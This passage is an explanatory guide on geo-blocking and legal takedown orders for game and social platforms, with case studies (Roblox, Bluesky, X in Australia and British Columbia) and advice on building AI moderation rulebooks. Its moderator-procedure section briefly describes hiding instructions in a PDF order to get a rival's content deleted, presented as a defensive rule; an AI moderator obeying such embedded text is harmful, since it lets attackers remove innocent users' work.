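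Both descriptions can be true of a company that acts before a government orders it to. But an operator that counts only formal orders in its transparency reports will leave out a restriction like this one, which affected every user in a country. The operator should record the restriction as a response to government pressure, even if it would also have imposed it for safety reasons.

Roblox has been fairly consistent about why chat remains off. In April 2026 its safety chief, Matt Kaufman, said in The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026) that the company had wanted time to improve its Arabic safety technology. The hardest part was the language models that judge a user's intent over time. Kaufman wanted these built for Arabic and able to follow children's colloquial speech as well as formal Arabic. He gave no date for bringing chat back,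 although Jordan and Kuwait had by then restored access to the platform itself.

In PocketGamer.biz's June interview *Roblox says "chat will remain off"* (2026), El Sheakh said chat would stay off in most of the region until Roblox's Arabic system came closer to the standard of its English one, which detected 98% of attempts to share personal information that could put players at risk. He gave no timeline. According to Ibrahim's *New accounts for children tie content and communication to real age* (2026), the company gave an Emirati newspaper seven reasons for the delay that same month. Four were technical, two concerned safety and only one was regulatory. When Al Shouk reported on the Arabic tools on 22 November 2026, chat was still off in the UAE, more than 14 months after the company had called the measure temporary.

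Switching off a feature is reasonable when the harm is grave and the filter can't be trusted to catch it, because the operator then needs to know only where the player is, not what each message means. The 98% figure is a poor guide to when chat should return, though. It measures how often an English filter catches one kind of dangerous message, but not how often it blocks harmless ones or whether it recognises an adult who spends weeks gaining a child's trust without asking for a phone number. El Sheakh gave no Arabic score for comparison, and "closer" doesn't specify what score would be enough. An operator that switches off chat should publish the score it requires, the current score and the date of its next review, so that players can tell whether the measure is temporary.

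The restriction also fits its stated reason badly, because it blocks chat by country when the weakness is in Arabic moderation. Most people in the UAE are foreigners, and those who chat in English lose a service that the English filter could moderate. An Arabic-speaking child in Berlin presumably keeps chat, with whatever Arabic moderation Roblox has. The block also covers adults, although the danger that prompted it is to children. Roblox now checks ages before it allows chat elsewhere, so it could propose reopening English chat to adults first. Regulators might refuse, because adults could write in Arabic as soon as chat opened, and a selfie doesn't prove who is using the phone.

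Some players may also move their conversations to other platforms, where Roblox can't see what an adult says to a child. Analysts cited in Gulf Daily News' *Roblox chat features suspended in Bahrain* expected this. Parents have also remained worried since the switch-off. *Parents confront Roblox with fears of children being groomed and extorted online* (Fouda, 2026) reports that parents confronted a Roblox official about grooming and online extortion at the World Police Summit in November 2026.

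Roblox has more at stake in the region than it did in 2025. CairoScene's *Roblox to Open Regional Headquarters in Riyadh* (August 2026) reported that the company plans to open an office to support game creators. An office gives Roblox better access to regulators and people who know the local dialects, but it also puts staff within the Saudi government's reach.

### Roblox in Russia

Russia's regulator blocked all of Roblox on 3 December 2025, cutting off an estimated 18 million users, and the government restored access on 10 June 2026 with only chat unavailable, according to Popa (2026) in *Russia unbans Roblox after 63,000 children complained*. The regulator had cited "extremist" material and "LGBT propaganda", and had also alleged that people on the platform sexually harassed children, tricked them into sending intimate photos and coerced them into violence. Roblox responded at the time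 that it was committed to safety and respected local laws.

When the block ended, the digital ministry credited new child-protection measures, including age-group restrictions on games, according to South China Morning Post's *Disgruntled parents and children force Russia to remove Roblox ban* (2026). The ministry also said Roblox had promised to keep fighting "undesirable content".

Roblox may not have built the age mechanism specifically for Russia. In April, it had announced accounts for younger users worldwide that tie games and communication to a checked age, and it planned to start introducing them in June. If that is what the ministry meant, Russia accepted a worldwide change to the product along with the local loss of chat. The promise about undesirable content is harder to assess, because a player in Kazan can't tell from it whether Roblox has hidden any games from her, or whether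 a game about a same-sex couple would count as undesirable.

A block on a whole service at least gets noticed. Children sent 63,000 letters complaining about Russia's ban on Roblox, and Popa reports that half of them said they wanted to leave the country. The Moscow Times' *Russia Backs Down on Roblox Ban After Children's Complaints* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin's spokesman acknowledged the letters soon after the ban. It is uncertain whether they changed the government's mind, since the ministry attributed the reversal to the company's compliance. But few children would have written to the Kremlin if one game had quietly disappeared from a search page.

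### German editions of games

For two decades, publishers made German editions of games about the Second World War. The German edition of Wolfenstein II, a 2017 shooter set in an America under Nazi occupation, replaced swastikas with an invented emblem and removed Hitler's moustache. Players elsewhere got the original. A national edition of a single-player game affects nobody in other countries, although some German critics complained that the changes made the regime's crimes harder to recognise.

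Sledgehammer Games had to deal with the same symbols in live matches when it released Call of Duty: WWII a week later. It left swastikas in the single-player story outside Germany but removed them from multiplayer everywhere, because it wanted players around the world to share one experience. It applied the strictest law to everyone, but only in the part of the game where people from different countries met. Players lost very little, since they could enjoy a team match without swastikas.

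The German restriction probably went further than the law required. Films had long relied on section 86a's exception for art. But a 1998 court ruling had treated a game's Nazi symbols as illegal, and the USK, the body that rates games in Germany, refused to rate games that contained them. Ordinary shops were unlikely to sell a game without a rating. In August 2018, after an attorney general called the old ruling outdated, the USK announced it would consider case by case whether a game's symbols served art, history or a similar purpose. The following year, Wolfenstein: Youngblood went on sale in Germany with its Nazi symbols intact.

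The wording of the statute didn't change in 2018, so an operator that waits for a new law before it reviews an overlay could keep one for years after the reason for it has gone. The operator should give each overlay an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it. The 2018 change did not cover players who display such symbols themselves, because the USK assesses only what a developer has put into a game.

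### Bluesky in Mississippi

Some laws apply to the whole service, so hiding individual messages doesn't help. In 2024, Mississippi passed a law that requires many online services to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. The law exempts video games, but any small operator that faces a similar demand can learn from how the social network Bluesky responded.

A federal judge blocked the law twice. An appeal court let the state enforce it from July 2025 while the case continued. On 14 August, the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that the companies challenging it hadn't shown enough harm to justify blocking it immediately. On 22 August, Bluesky blocked every internet address that appeared to be in Mississippi.

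Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025) explains why the company blocked its app in the state. The law would have required it to collect sensitive information from all users there and track which ones were children. Bluesky said its small team couldn't spare the resources to build such a system, and the penalty for not complying could reach $10,000 per user. Blocked users saw a message that named the law and explained the decision. The block applied only to Bluesky's own app. Other apps on the same network could make their own choice, and some Mississippi users switched to them.

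Others used a VPN, including four of the six users the Mississippi Free Press interviewed for *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults*. Another of the six found that the app worked on her phone's mobile data but not on Wi-Fi, so she could be counted as in or out of Mississippi from the same place, depending on how she connected.

The block also affected people outside the state. Someone who handles IT for a church in Shreveport, on the far side of Louisiana, complained on a forum run by the church's internet provider, Comcast, that Bluesky had blocked the church. A Comcast employee replied that other companies map internet addresses to places and that the church would have to ask them for a correction. An operator that buys such a map should let people dispute their location on the block page, because users who have never heard of these companies can't be expected to find the right one.

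On 8 December 2025, Bluesky reopened in Mississippi to adults who proved their age through an outside service, but continued to exclude everyone under 18. It had already built the checks for Australia. Bluesky's *Our Approach to Age Assurance* (2025) says that the company still refused to track children in the detail the law required. Excluding them meant it did not have to track them. This block was much narrower than the first, but teenagers who had done nothing wrong lost their accounts.

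Larger platforms had taken the opposite risk. When Bluesky reopened, the Mississippi Free Press found that Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X still hadn't introduced the checks. The appeal court heard the state's case in February 2026, according to NetChoice, the trade group that brought the challenge. If the courts strike down the law, Bluesky will have shut out a whole state for three and a half months unnecessarily. Its decision may still have been reasonable, since a small company might not survive a single enforcement action. But the chance that a law will be struck down is a reason to treat a withdrawal during litigation as provisional and to keep users' accounts and data ready for their return.

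Bluesky also responded differently to different age laws. In South Dakota and Wyoming, it introduced age checks without blocking everyone who hadn't passed one. It excluded under-16s in Virginia and under-18s in Tennessee, and restricted some content and features for minors in Brazil. Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* reported that, in response to Mississippi's law, the online journal Dreamwidth also planned to block the state, while the neighbourhood network Nextdoor only stopped under-18s there from opening accounts. An operator should look for a measure as narrow as Nextdoor's before it considers leaving.

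### Travellers and silent restrictions

Geo-blocking can't be more accurate than the location data behind it. A court blocked Utah's attempt to deal with VPNs by law. Slashdot's *Court Agrees with EFF* (2026) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, arguing that the law demanded something technically impossible. An operator can make evasion less common, but it shouldn't promise a government that nobody will get around the block.

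Even when an operator knows where a traveller is, it has to choose between the rules of that country and those of her home country. Suppose a player from Munich spends a week in Dubai, where her game has switched off chat. If the operator goes by IP address, she loses chat for the week. If it goes by the country on her account, she keeps chat, but so does someone from Dubai who once listed Germany as their country. Current location is normally the better test for laws about what people may see or do in a country. Consumer rights are more likely to depend on where she lives, so if the operator restricts her use of something she has paid for, it should only suspend that use until she returns home.

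The operator should check a player's location before she joins a match and keep the result until the match ends. Otherwise, she could be cut off from her team in the middle of a fight if her phone switches networks. The operator should also tell her about the restriction before she queues, so she can choose a game that doesn't require talking.

Telling people about a hidden message is harder in a lobby than on a social network, because the notice can reveal where another player is. If the operator tells the German player that it has hidden his message "in Russia", he learns that someone in the lobby is there, and with twelve players he might work out who. A hostile player could even send forbidden phrases on purpose to learn where the others live. Saying nothing is worse, because the author believes that everyone has read his message, and the player in Russia doesn't know that he has missed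 part of the conversation.

A less specific notice avoids most of this. The author could see "Some players may not receive this message" and get the details later through support. The player in Russia could see that the operator has hidden a message because of a local rule. To make probing harder, the game can show the author's notice whenever a message falls under any country's overlay, whether or not a player from that country is in the room.

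## Respond to orders for worldwide removal

An order to remove content worldwide, rather than block it locally, also takes it from people in countries where it is lawful. In a game, such orders usually concern content the operator stores, such as player-built worlds, avatars, uploaded pictures, account names and recorded matches. They rarely concern live speech, because it is over before a judge hears of it.

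A court may want content removed worldwide because people can use a VPN to get around a local block. It may also reason that a victim in its territory suffers whenever someone abroad sees the content. A court that has power over a company can order it to act in other countries, much as courts freeze a debtor's foreign bank accounts.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for Google to drop a firm's websites from search results worldwide. The firm, Datalink, was selling a rival's network hardware as its own and had ignored court orders to stop. Google had removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search site, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and buyers could still find it through Google's other sites. The court said Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would break another country's law. Google then persuaded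 an American court to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, but the Canadian trial court kept it in force because the American ruling didn't forbid Google to comply.

### What EU law allows

*Google v CNIL* concerned the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the EU ask a search engine to remove some results for their name. Google removed such results from its European sites but not from google.com. In March 2016 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove them from every version of its site. Google appealed, and the French court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) how widely results must be removed.

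The judges agreed that a link seen from abroad can harm someone in the EU, and that EU lawmakers could therefore require worldwide removal, but found that the lawmakers hadn't done so. Many countries have no right to have links removed, or weigh privacy against access to information differently, and nothing in the legislation showed that EU lawmakers meant to decide that balance for them. Google had to remove the results throughout the EU and at least seriously discourage people there from reaching them through its other sites. IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019) points out that EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide removal, so a national court or regulator can still order it where appropriate. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020.

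Nine days after that judgment, the same court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, decided *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). A Facebook user had shared an article about Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leader of Austria's Greens, and called her a "lousy traitor of the people" and a member of a "fascist party". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop publishing the comment, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. The EU court held that a national court may order a host to remove identical comments, whoever posts them, and "equivalent" ones whose message is essentially the same. The order has to give enough detail, such as the person's name and the offending statement, for the host to find copies with automated tools without judging each one itself. The directive that governed hosts set no territorial limit, so the order could apply worldwide, provided the national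 court took international law into account.

Facebook and digital rights activists objected most to the part about equivalent content, which they considered vague, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Their concern was reasonable. A filter can match identical text reliably and with little computing power, but a model that flags "traitor" near a politician's name will also catch news reports about the case and posts defending her. If the order applies worldwide, each mistake removes a lawful post in every country.

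### The Australian stabbing video

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sought worldwide removal under a statute that didn't expressly provide for it. On 15 April 2024, an attacker repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a live-streamed sermon in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. The next day the commissioner ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove an 11-second video of the attack from 65 URLs. X blocked those URLs for users with Australian IP addresses. The commissioner objected that many Australians use VPNs, and obtained a temporary injunction requiring X to hide the posts from everyone.

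In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend the injunction. The statute defines removal as making material inaccessible to all users in Australia. Kennett read this as everyone physically there, whatever their IP address, so X's block didn't achieve removal. But X had to take only the steps that the law could reasonably require. Worldwide removal wasn't one of them, because the commissioner would then be deciding what people in every country could see. Comity ordinarily leaves that choice to each country's own government.

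The injunction's likely results also counted against it. Both sides' experts on American law agreed that a US court wouldn't enforce it, and people could still find the video on other sites. Kennett added that X could easily have justified deleting the video voluntarily and wouldn't have broken any American law by doing so. eSafety (2024) named Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok, Reddit and Telegram among the companies that complied with its removal requests, and noted that X itself had reported deleting 40,000 items worldwide after complaints that they were illegal.

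The courts never finally decided how far the removal notice reached. The commissioner had considered other measures, including blocking access to X through VPNs, but dropped the court case in June 2024, according to iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X*. X's separate challenge to the notice ended in October, when a tribunal made orders that both sides had agreed to. eSafety (2024) said it preferred to wait for a government review of the law rather than test the question in a case about this video.

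By then, a teenager in Southport, England, had searched X for the footage minutes before he left home and murdered three girls on 29 July 2024. The public inquiry's *Phase 1 report volume 1* called it "deeply regrettable" that X kept hosting the full video after learning this. The inquiry accepted that X had acted lawfully and did not find that the footage caused the attack. It suggested that X could have banned posts showing the stabbing itself while allowing footage of what came before and after.

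The Southport case is a serious objection to leaving each country to act for itself. British law didn't forbid the footage, so no British regulator could order X to remove it, and the Australian block didn't protect people in Britain. Still, the case is a better argument for stricter house rules, or for a change in British law, than for letting an Australian official choose what people in Britain can watch.

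### Two decisions in British Columbia

The same tribunal member in British Columbia decided the question differently the second time. The applicant was a transgender woman known as TR. CP24's *Elon Musk's X platform handed $100K penalty in landmark B.C. intimate images* (2025) describes the image as altered to put her head on a masculine body. In March 2025, the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered internet platforms to remove and delete it. X blocked it throughout Canada because it can't block content in a single province. One account kept reposting the image, and X blocked each new post after TR reported it.

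In *Re X Corp* (2025), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal fined X C$100,000 for not removing an image it had been ordered to remove. X had argued that the province's power ends at its borders. Vice-chair Eric Regehr treated this as a constitutional argument, which the tribunal has no authority to consider, so he presumed the law valid. X also gave no reason for blocking the image instead of deleting it, although it deletes posts that break its own terms.

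Regehr gave X little credit for acting quickly. TR still knew that most of the world could see the image, as could people in Canada who used a VPN. The fine was the maximum for one application, and it went to the province, not to TR. A company fined the daily maximum of C$5,000 reaches that limit after 20 days, and further delay then costs it nothing unless the victim applies again.

TR did apply again. Meanwhile, X asked a court to review the first decision, which left the province's attorney general "deeply disturbed", according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. Attorney General ‘deeply disturbed’ by social media giant’s intimate image case* (2025). On 2 November 2026, Regehr refused to impose a second penalty. He found that X had not met the "strict terms" of the order but had made "every reasonable effort" to comply, according to Steacy's *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*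 (2026). Under the tribunal's rules, such effort is one factor it may consider before imposing a penalty.

The result changed largely because X argued its case properly. In 2025 it had written a few lines on a form and had not responded to repeated invitations to send evidence. In 2026 it filed detailed evidence, including an affidavit from a legal expert who argued that the image wouldn't be illegal in the United States and that American courts had refused to enforce Canadian orders about online content. X also relied on comity. Regehr used that principle to interpret the statute, which probably let him avoid the constitutional question he had no power to decide.

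The Canadian Press' *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined* (2026) quotes Regehr describing a court's conclusion that such an order would "govern a foreign corporation's operations in a foreign country". This closely matches Kennett's reasoning about the stabbing video. The same report says Regehr reversed the fine, but Steacy's fuller account says he refused to impose an additional one and no court had yet published a ruling on the first, so X may still owe the C$100,000. Regehr also refused to make TR pay X's legal fees of about US$119,000, partly because that could deter other victims.

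### Ofcom, 4chan and American counter-measures

The British regulator Ofcom is also in dispute with a company that rejects its authority, the anonymous American message board 4chan, but Ofcom isn't demanding worldwide removal. The Online Safety Act requires services with enough links to the UK to assess risks and protect their users there. 4chan denies that the act can bind it. In October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for failing to answer requests for information. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines totalling £520,000, mostly for lacking age checks.

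4chan refused to pay. In August 2025, it and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment and had no force in the United States. The suit faces an obstacle because foreign state bodies are generally immune from suit in American courts.

Ofcom has accepted UK-wide blocks from other services, and closed investigations into several file-sharing sites after they shut out British users. It was stricter with a suicide forum that blocked UK addresses in July 2025. Ofcom objected when the forum's landing page promoted ways around the block, and later followed up evidence that people in the UK could still open a mirror copy of the site. Ofcom apparently doesn't require a block to defeat every VPN, but the operator must maintain it and not help people evade it.

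The United States has made foreign orders harder to enforce. The SPEECH Act of 2010 stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet First Amendment standards. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans, and in December it barred five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could violate US consumer law.

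The SPEECH Act doesn't forbid an American operator to delete anything, so it doesn't conflict with a foreign removal order. Ferguson's warning comes closer to creating a conflict, since an operator that deletes an American's post because of a British or German order may have to explain itself to the commission, but the warning is a letter and doesn't have the force of a statute. An operator that removes the post under its own published rule, applied to everyone, should be in a much stronger position than one that promised free expression and then deleted the post at a foreign regulator's request.

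### Should the kind of harm decide the reach?

The victim has a strong case for having an intimate image deleted everywhere. The injury doesn't depend on the laws or customs of the viewer's country, and with a block, the victim still has to search for new copies and report each one, as TR did. Deleting the image also barely limits public debate, because people can discuss any subject without it. British Columbia's attorney general, Nikki Sharma, argued that partial measures fall short of the protection survivors deserve, according to CFNR.

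American law is now partly consistent with this. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real pictures. The act covers public services that mainly carry user-created content, such as games, so it probably applies to a platform like Roblox. A victim abroad may get an image deleted more quickly under this act than by asking a local court for a worldwide removal order. But the act won't help with every image, and X's expert considered TR's image lawful in the United States.

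The free-expression argument against worldwide removal is that other governments would use the same power. If a Canadian tribunal can order a post deleted worldwide, a Russian court can claim the same right over a message about a husband. Kennett noted the fear that various regimes might use such a power for purposes "not all of which would be benign". Even a regulator acting in good faith can get a case wrong, and a worldwide deletion then applies its mistake in every country.

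A second Australian dispute shows the harm such a mistake could do. In 2024 the eSafety Commissioner ordered the removal of a post on X by Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner, which misgendered a transgender man and suggested that transgender people belong in a psychiatric ward. X blocked it in Australia. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2025) set the removal notice aside in July 2025. Although the post was offensive, the law required an intent to cause serious harm, and the tribunal wasn't satisfied that Elston had one. By then, readers outside Australia had been able to judge the post for themselves for more than a year, which a worldwide order would have prevented.

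The kind of harm should therefore matter a great deal, but the operator can't rely on the ordering country's description of it, since Russia also describes its propaganda ban as protecting people. It is more useful to ask whether the content exposes an identifiable person, whether that person wants it gone, and whether the harm comes from the exposure or from an opinion that others may want to hear. TR's image exposes an identifiable person who wants it gone, and the harm comes from the exposure. The insult to Glawischnig-Piesczek also names a person who wanted it removed, but she was a politician and the comment was about her politics. The stabbing video is difficult because the bishop himself thought people should be allowed to see it.

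Blocking the image only in Canada was enough for X to avoid a second penalty, but it was still a poor way to treat TR. An operator whose own rules clearly ban intimate images can delete one everywhere as soon as it confirms what the image is, without settling how far British Columbia's power extends. For political and religious speech, the operator should at most block the content in the country that made the order, and only if the order passes the human-rights test.

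### A procedure for the AI moderator

Legal orders can arrive without going through the legal department, as when TR sent X the tribunal's order herself, along with reports of particular posts. A model that treated her message as an ordinary complaint and checked the image only against the game's code of conduct could close the case without anyone noticing the order.

The moderator should therefore flag any message that mentions a court, regulator or police force, cites a statute or sets a legal deadline. It can copy out who issued the demand, what content it covers, what it requires and by when. It shouldn't decide whether the demand is binding, since even officials can leave that unclear. In 2024 eSafety sent X a "complaint alert" about a post by Celine Baumgarten, an Australian activist, without issuing a formal notice. X blocked the post in Australia, and a tribunal later treated the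 alert as a removal notice that she could challenge. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the regulator's appeal in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026). An operator that receives such a message should ask the sender whether it is an order or a request, and under which power it was sent.

Staff then have to check that the order is genuine. They should contact the issuing body using details from its official website, never those in the message. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave user data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from police, so a convincing letterhead is weak evidence. Searching a public register can help, but a missing entry doesn't prove forgery. British Columbia's tribunal, for example, normally doesn't publish its protection orders. The model should also treat the document only as evidence and not follow any instructions in it. Otherwise, someone could hide an instruction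 in a PDF to get a rival's work deleted.

While staff check the order, the moderator can impose a temporary restriction that it can easily undo. How widely the restriction should apply depends on the content.

| Content | Before staff verify the order | After they verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image or nude avatar of an identifiable person | Hide it everywhere | Keep it hidden everywhere while a lawyer decides on deletion |
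| Video of a real attack | Hide it from minors and show adults a warning first | Also block it in the country that made the order |
| Political or religious speech | Leave it up unless it breaks a house rule | Block it only in that country, once a lawyer agrees |

Under the first row, someone could use a forged order to get an innocent picture hidden for a few hours. That risk is acceptable because thousands of people can copy a real intimate image in the same time, but the moderator should look at the picture before hiding it, and a person should review the decision the same day. Australian removal notices normally allow only 24 hours, so the operator needs staff who can verify orders at weekends. Suspected sexual images of children need a separate process. The moderator should hide them everywhere immediately, without waiting for an order, and specialists should handle the reporting and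 storage that the law requires.

The moderator can also spare the victim from reporting every copy by automatically hiding files that match the original exactly and sending altered versions to a human reviewer. For text, it should match the exact words covered by the order and leave "equivalent" statements to a reviewer, who can tell an insult from a news report that quotes it.

The operator should ask a lawyer whether to remove content worldwide. The lawyer needs the exact wording of the order and the statute behind it. In Australia, "removed" means inaccessible to users in that country, but the British Columbia order required X to delete the image. The lawyer also needs to know how precise a block the operator can build, where it has staff and assets, and whether any other law requires it to keep the content up. If the operator decides to do less than the order requires, it should explain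 why before the deadline and offer evidence that its block works. It can also ask the court to narrow the order, or appeal.

Suppose a Russian court orders the operator of the invented lobby to delete the message about the husband from its servers and from every player's chat history. The operator has already hidden the message from the player in Russia, so the moderator changes nothing and passes the order to a lawyer. If the Californian uploads a nude avatar with the German player's face, and the German player submits a court order against it, the moderator immediately hides the avatar from everyone. The lawyer can work out later how far the German court's power extends.

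## Write the rulebooks and test the model

Most messages never involve a court order, and no lawyer will read them, so the operator has to turn its lawyers' decisions into rules that a model can apply on its own. It is easier to keep one baseline rulebook, with a short overlay for whatever a country's law adds to it, than to write a full rulebook for every country. With separate rulebooks, the operator would have to make each change to its hate-speech rules dozens of times, and the copies would soon differ.

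### Layering the rules

Each overlay should cite the law it is based on and include start and expiry dates, so that an adjudicator can tell which version was in force when a player sent the disputed message.

The rulebooks also need an order of precedence. The baseline comes first. An overlay can only add restrictions to the baseline, and only for the players it covers, so two players in the same room can have different overlays. A player's own stricter filter comes last and changes only what that player receives. If one law appears to require what another forbids, the model should leave the case to a lawyer. Nothing a player types can change any of this, even if it reads like an instruction to the model.

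The model should also be able to answer "unsure" and pick a reason from a short list, such as unknown location, missing context, unfamiliar slang or an unclear rule. An adjudicator can pass these cases to a person, but a live filter can't wait for one, so each rule has to state what happens to the message in the meantime. If half the "unsure" answers for one country give an unclear rule as the reason, someone should rewrite the rule.

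Pasting the baseline, every overlay and the order of precedence into one long prompt is unreliable, as Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. Models are meant to put their developer's instructions above the operator's, so other instructions may outrank a rule that looks absolute in the operator's prompt.

Ordinary software can apply the order of precedence instead. It queries the model about whether a message breaks the baseline, then separately about each overlay that covers someone in the room, supplying only that overlay's text. The software then combines the answers. If Russia is the only country in the invented lobby with an overlay, each message needs two queries. A room with players from ten such countries would need eleven, which takes more computation but prevents one country's rule from affecting the answer about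 another's.

### A sample overlay

This overlay is invented. Its definition is a cautious guess at how a Russian court would read the propaganda ban, and a Russian lawyer would have to check it.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Dates | In force from 1 December 2026. Expires on 1 June 2027 unless a lawyer renews it. |
| Trigger | An adult whose location field says "Russia" would receive the message. The author's location makes no difference. |
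| Definition | Text that promotes same-sex relationships or presents them as equal to others, including a favourable mention of the author's own same-sex partner. |
| Exceptions | Neutral mentions of news, law or medicine. Abuse of gay people, which the baseline covers. |
| Permitted measures | Hide the text from that player and show the local-rule notice. Do not warn, mute or ban the author, or record anyone's sexual orientation. |
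| If unsure | Deliver the message and record the reason. |

The trigger covers only adults because Russian law is stricter about what minors may see, so they need an overlay of their own.

The lobby message, "My husband shoots better than you", fits this definition only if a man wrote it. A filter that reads only that line can't tell, and the operator shouldn't guess players' sex from their names or voices. The filter should return "unsure" and deliver the message. If the player in Russia complains, an adjudicator that reads the whole conversation may find that the author is a man and hide the message from that player's chat history. The operator could also drop the words about partners from the definition. The rule would then be easier to apply and would hide fewer messages, but the operator's legal risk would increase.

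### Written rules or past decisions

An operator can explain a rule to a model in words, or show it how moderators decided earlier cases. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared the two approaches on Bluesky posts in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements.

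In one test, the models received up to 3,000 words of policy, made up of definitions, the reasons behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. In the other, they received typical past decisions on ten posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts. The researchers scored the models by F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed violations. On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the past decisions. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.52 and 0.47, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22, because it caught only 12% of the harmful posts.

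Only about 27 of the random posts were harmful, so the small differences between rules and examples mean little. The differences in speed and cost are clearer. Examples made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost of the commercial models, partly because the examples included images.

The detailed rules helped more than any other part of the policy. With definitions alone, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the details roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%, which is a good reason to write exceptions into an overlay. Detailed rules can still be concise. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which covers reports of illegal content in Germany, recommends clear sections and bullet points because wordy prompts reduce accuracy. It also recommends showing the model examples of content that breaks a rule and examples that don't.

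The models did best with typical examples of each violation. They did much worse when the examples were the past posts most similar to the one under review, because the models then flagged too many posts as rude. An operator that uses old decisions as precedents should review them first, since the researchers considered 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled harmful to be safe.

A model trained for safety filtering may be a poor choice for overlays. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

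In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results from past decisions by using far more of them. Most of the team work at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, and they collected 50,000 posts from it about hostility between men and women. Twenty expert moderators had sorted all the posts into four levels of risk. The team kept 5,000 posts to test their system, CaseLaw.

CaseLaw first condenses a new post into a summary that keeps the most suspicious original phrases. It then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions. Each case votes only if the new post meets that case's own similarity threshold. CaseLaw assigns the risk level with the most votes, or sends the post to a person if no case qualifies.

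The researchers also tested a revised policy with new exemptions, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. CaseLaw adapts by relabelling the cases in its library, without retraining any model. The table gives average precision (of the posts assigned to a level, the share that belonged there) and recall (of the posts that belonged at a level, the share the system found).

| Method | Precision / recall before the change | After the change |
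|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also sees similar cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, fine-tuned | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B with the written policy only | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

Keeping CaseLaw stable took a lot of human work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 training cases needed new labels. An operator writing its first overlay for a small country might not have 80 cases. The study also covers only one subject on one Chinese platform, so written rules might do better on a subject that is easier to define than hostility between the sexes.

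An operator should therefore start a new overlay with written rules and a few typical examples, and build a case library as its adjudicators decide disputes. It should label each case with a country and a date, so that Russian decisions don't guide German ones and the operator can find the cases that a new law affects.

### Communities that paste in their own rules

Many private game servers have volunteer moderators who write their own rules. If they give those rules to a model, they can change how it moderates by editing a sentence. Neumann and colleagues, who ran no experiment, predict that using a model this way can weaken a community's control over its own norms.

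Neumann and colleagues worry mainly that volunteers will lose practice at discussing hard cases if a model decides them. Volunteers learn what their community tolerates through these discussions, and use that knowledge to revise the rules. They may also start rewriting rules so that the model understands them, and the community's norms would then partly depend on what the current model can handle. Some moderators may keep the prompt secret so that players can't get round it, but members then can't read the rules that govern them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people's decisions.

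These concerns seem well founded for disputes, but less so for obvious spam, which teaches volunteers little. A community can let the model handle spam, keep hard cases for its members and publish the prompt. It should also test the model on its own past disputes, because a rule such as "no insults" leaves the definition of an insult to the model.

### What models know about local law and usage

*SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test models on local standards worldwide. Its 2,342 questions are based on norms and laws from 50 countries and more than 400 regions and ethnic groups, such as the norm that a green hat is an offensive gift in China. GPT-4-turbo generated the norms before other models and human reviewers checked them, so norms that were not in its training data are probably missing. The questions test how well a model answers a user, not how it judges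 what one player says to another.

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the law of China, California and Germany, using 6,149 questions on 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and on a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

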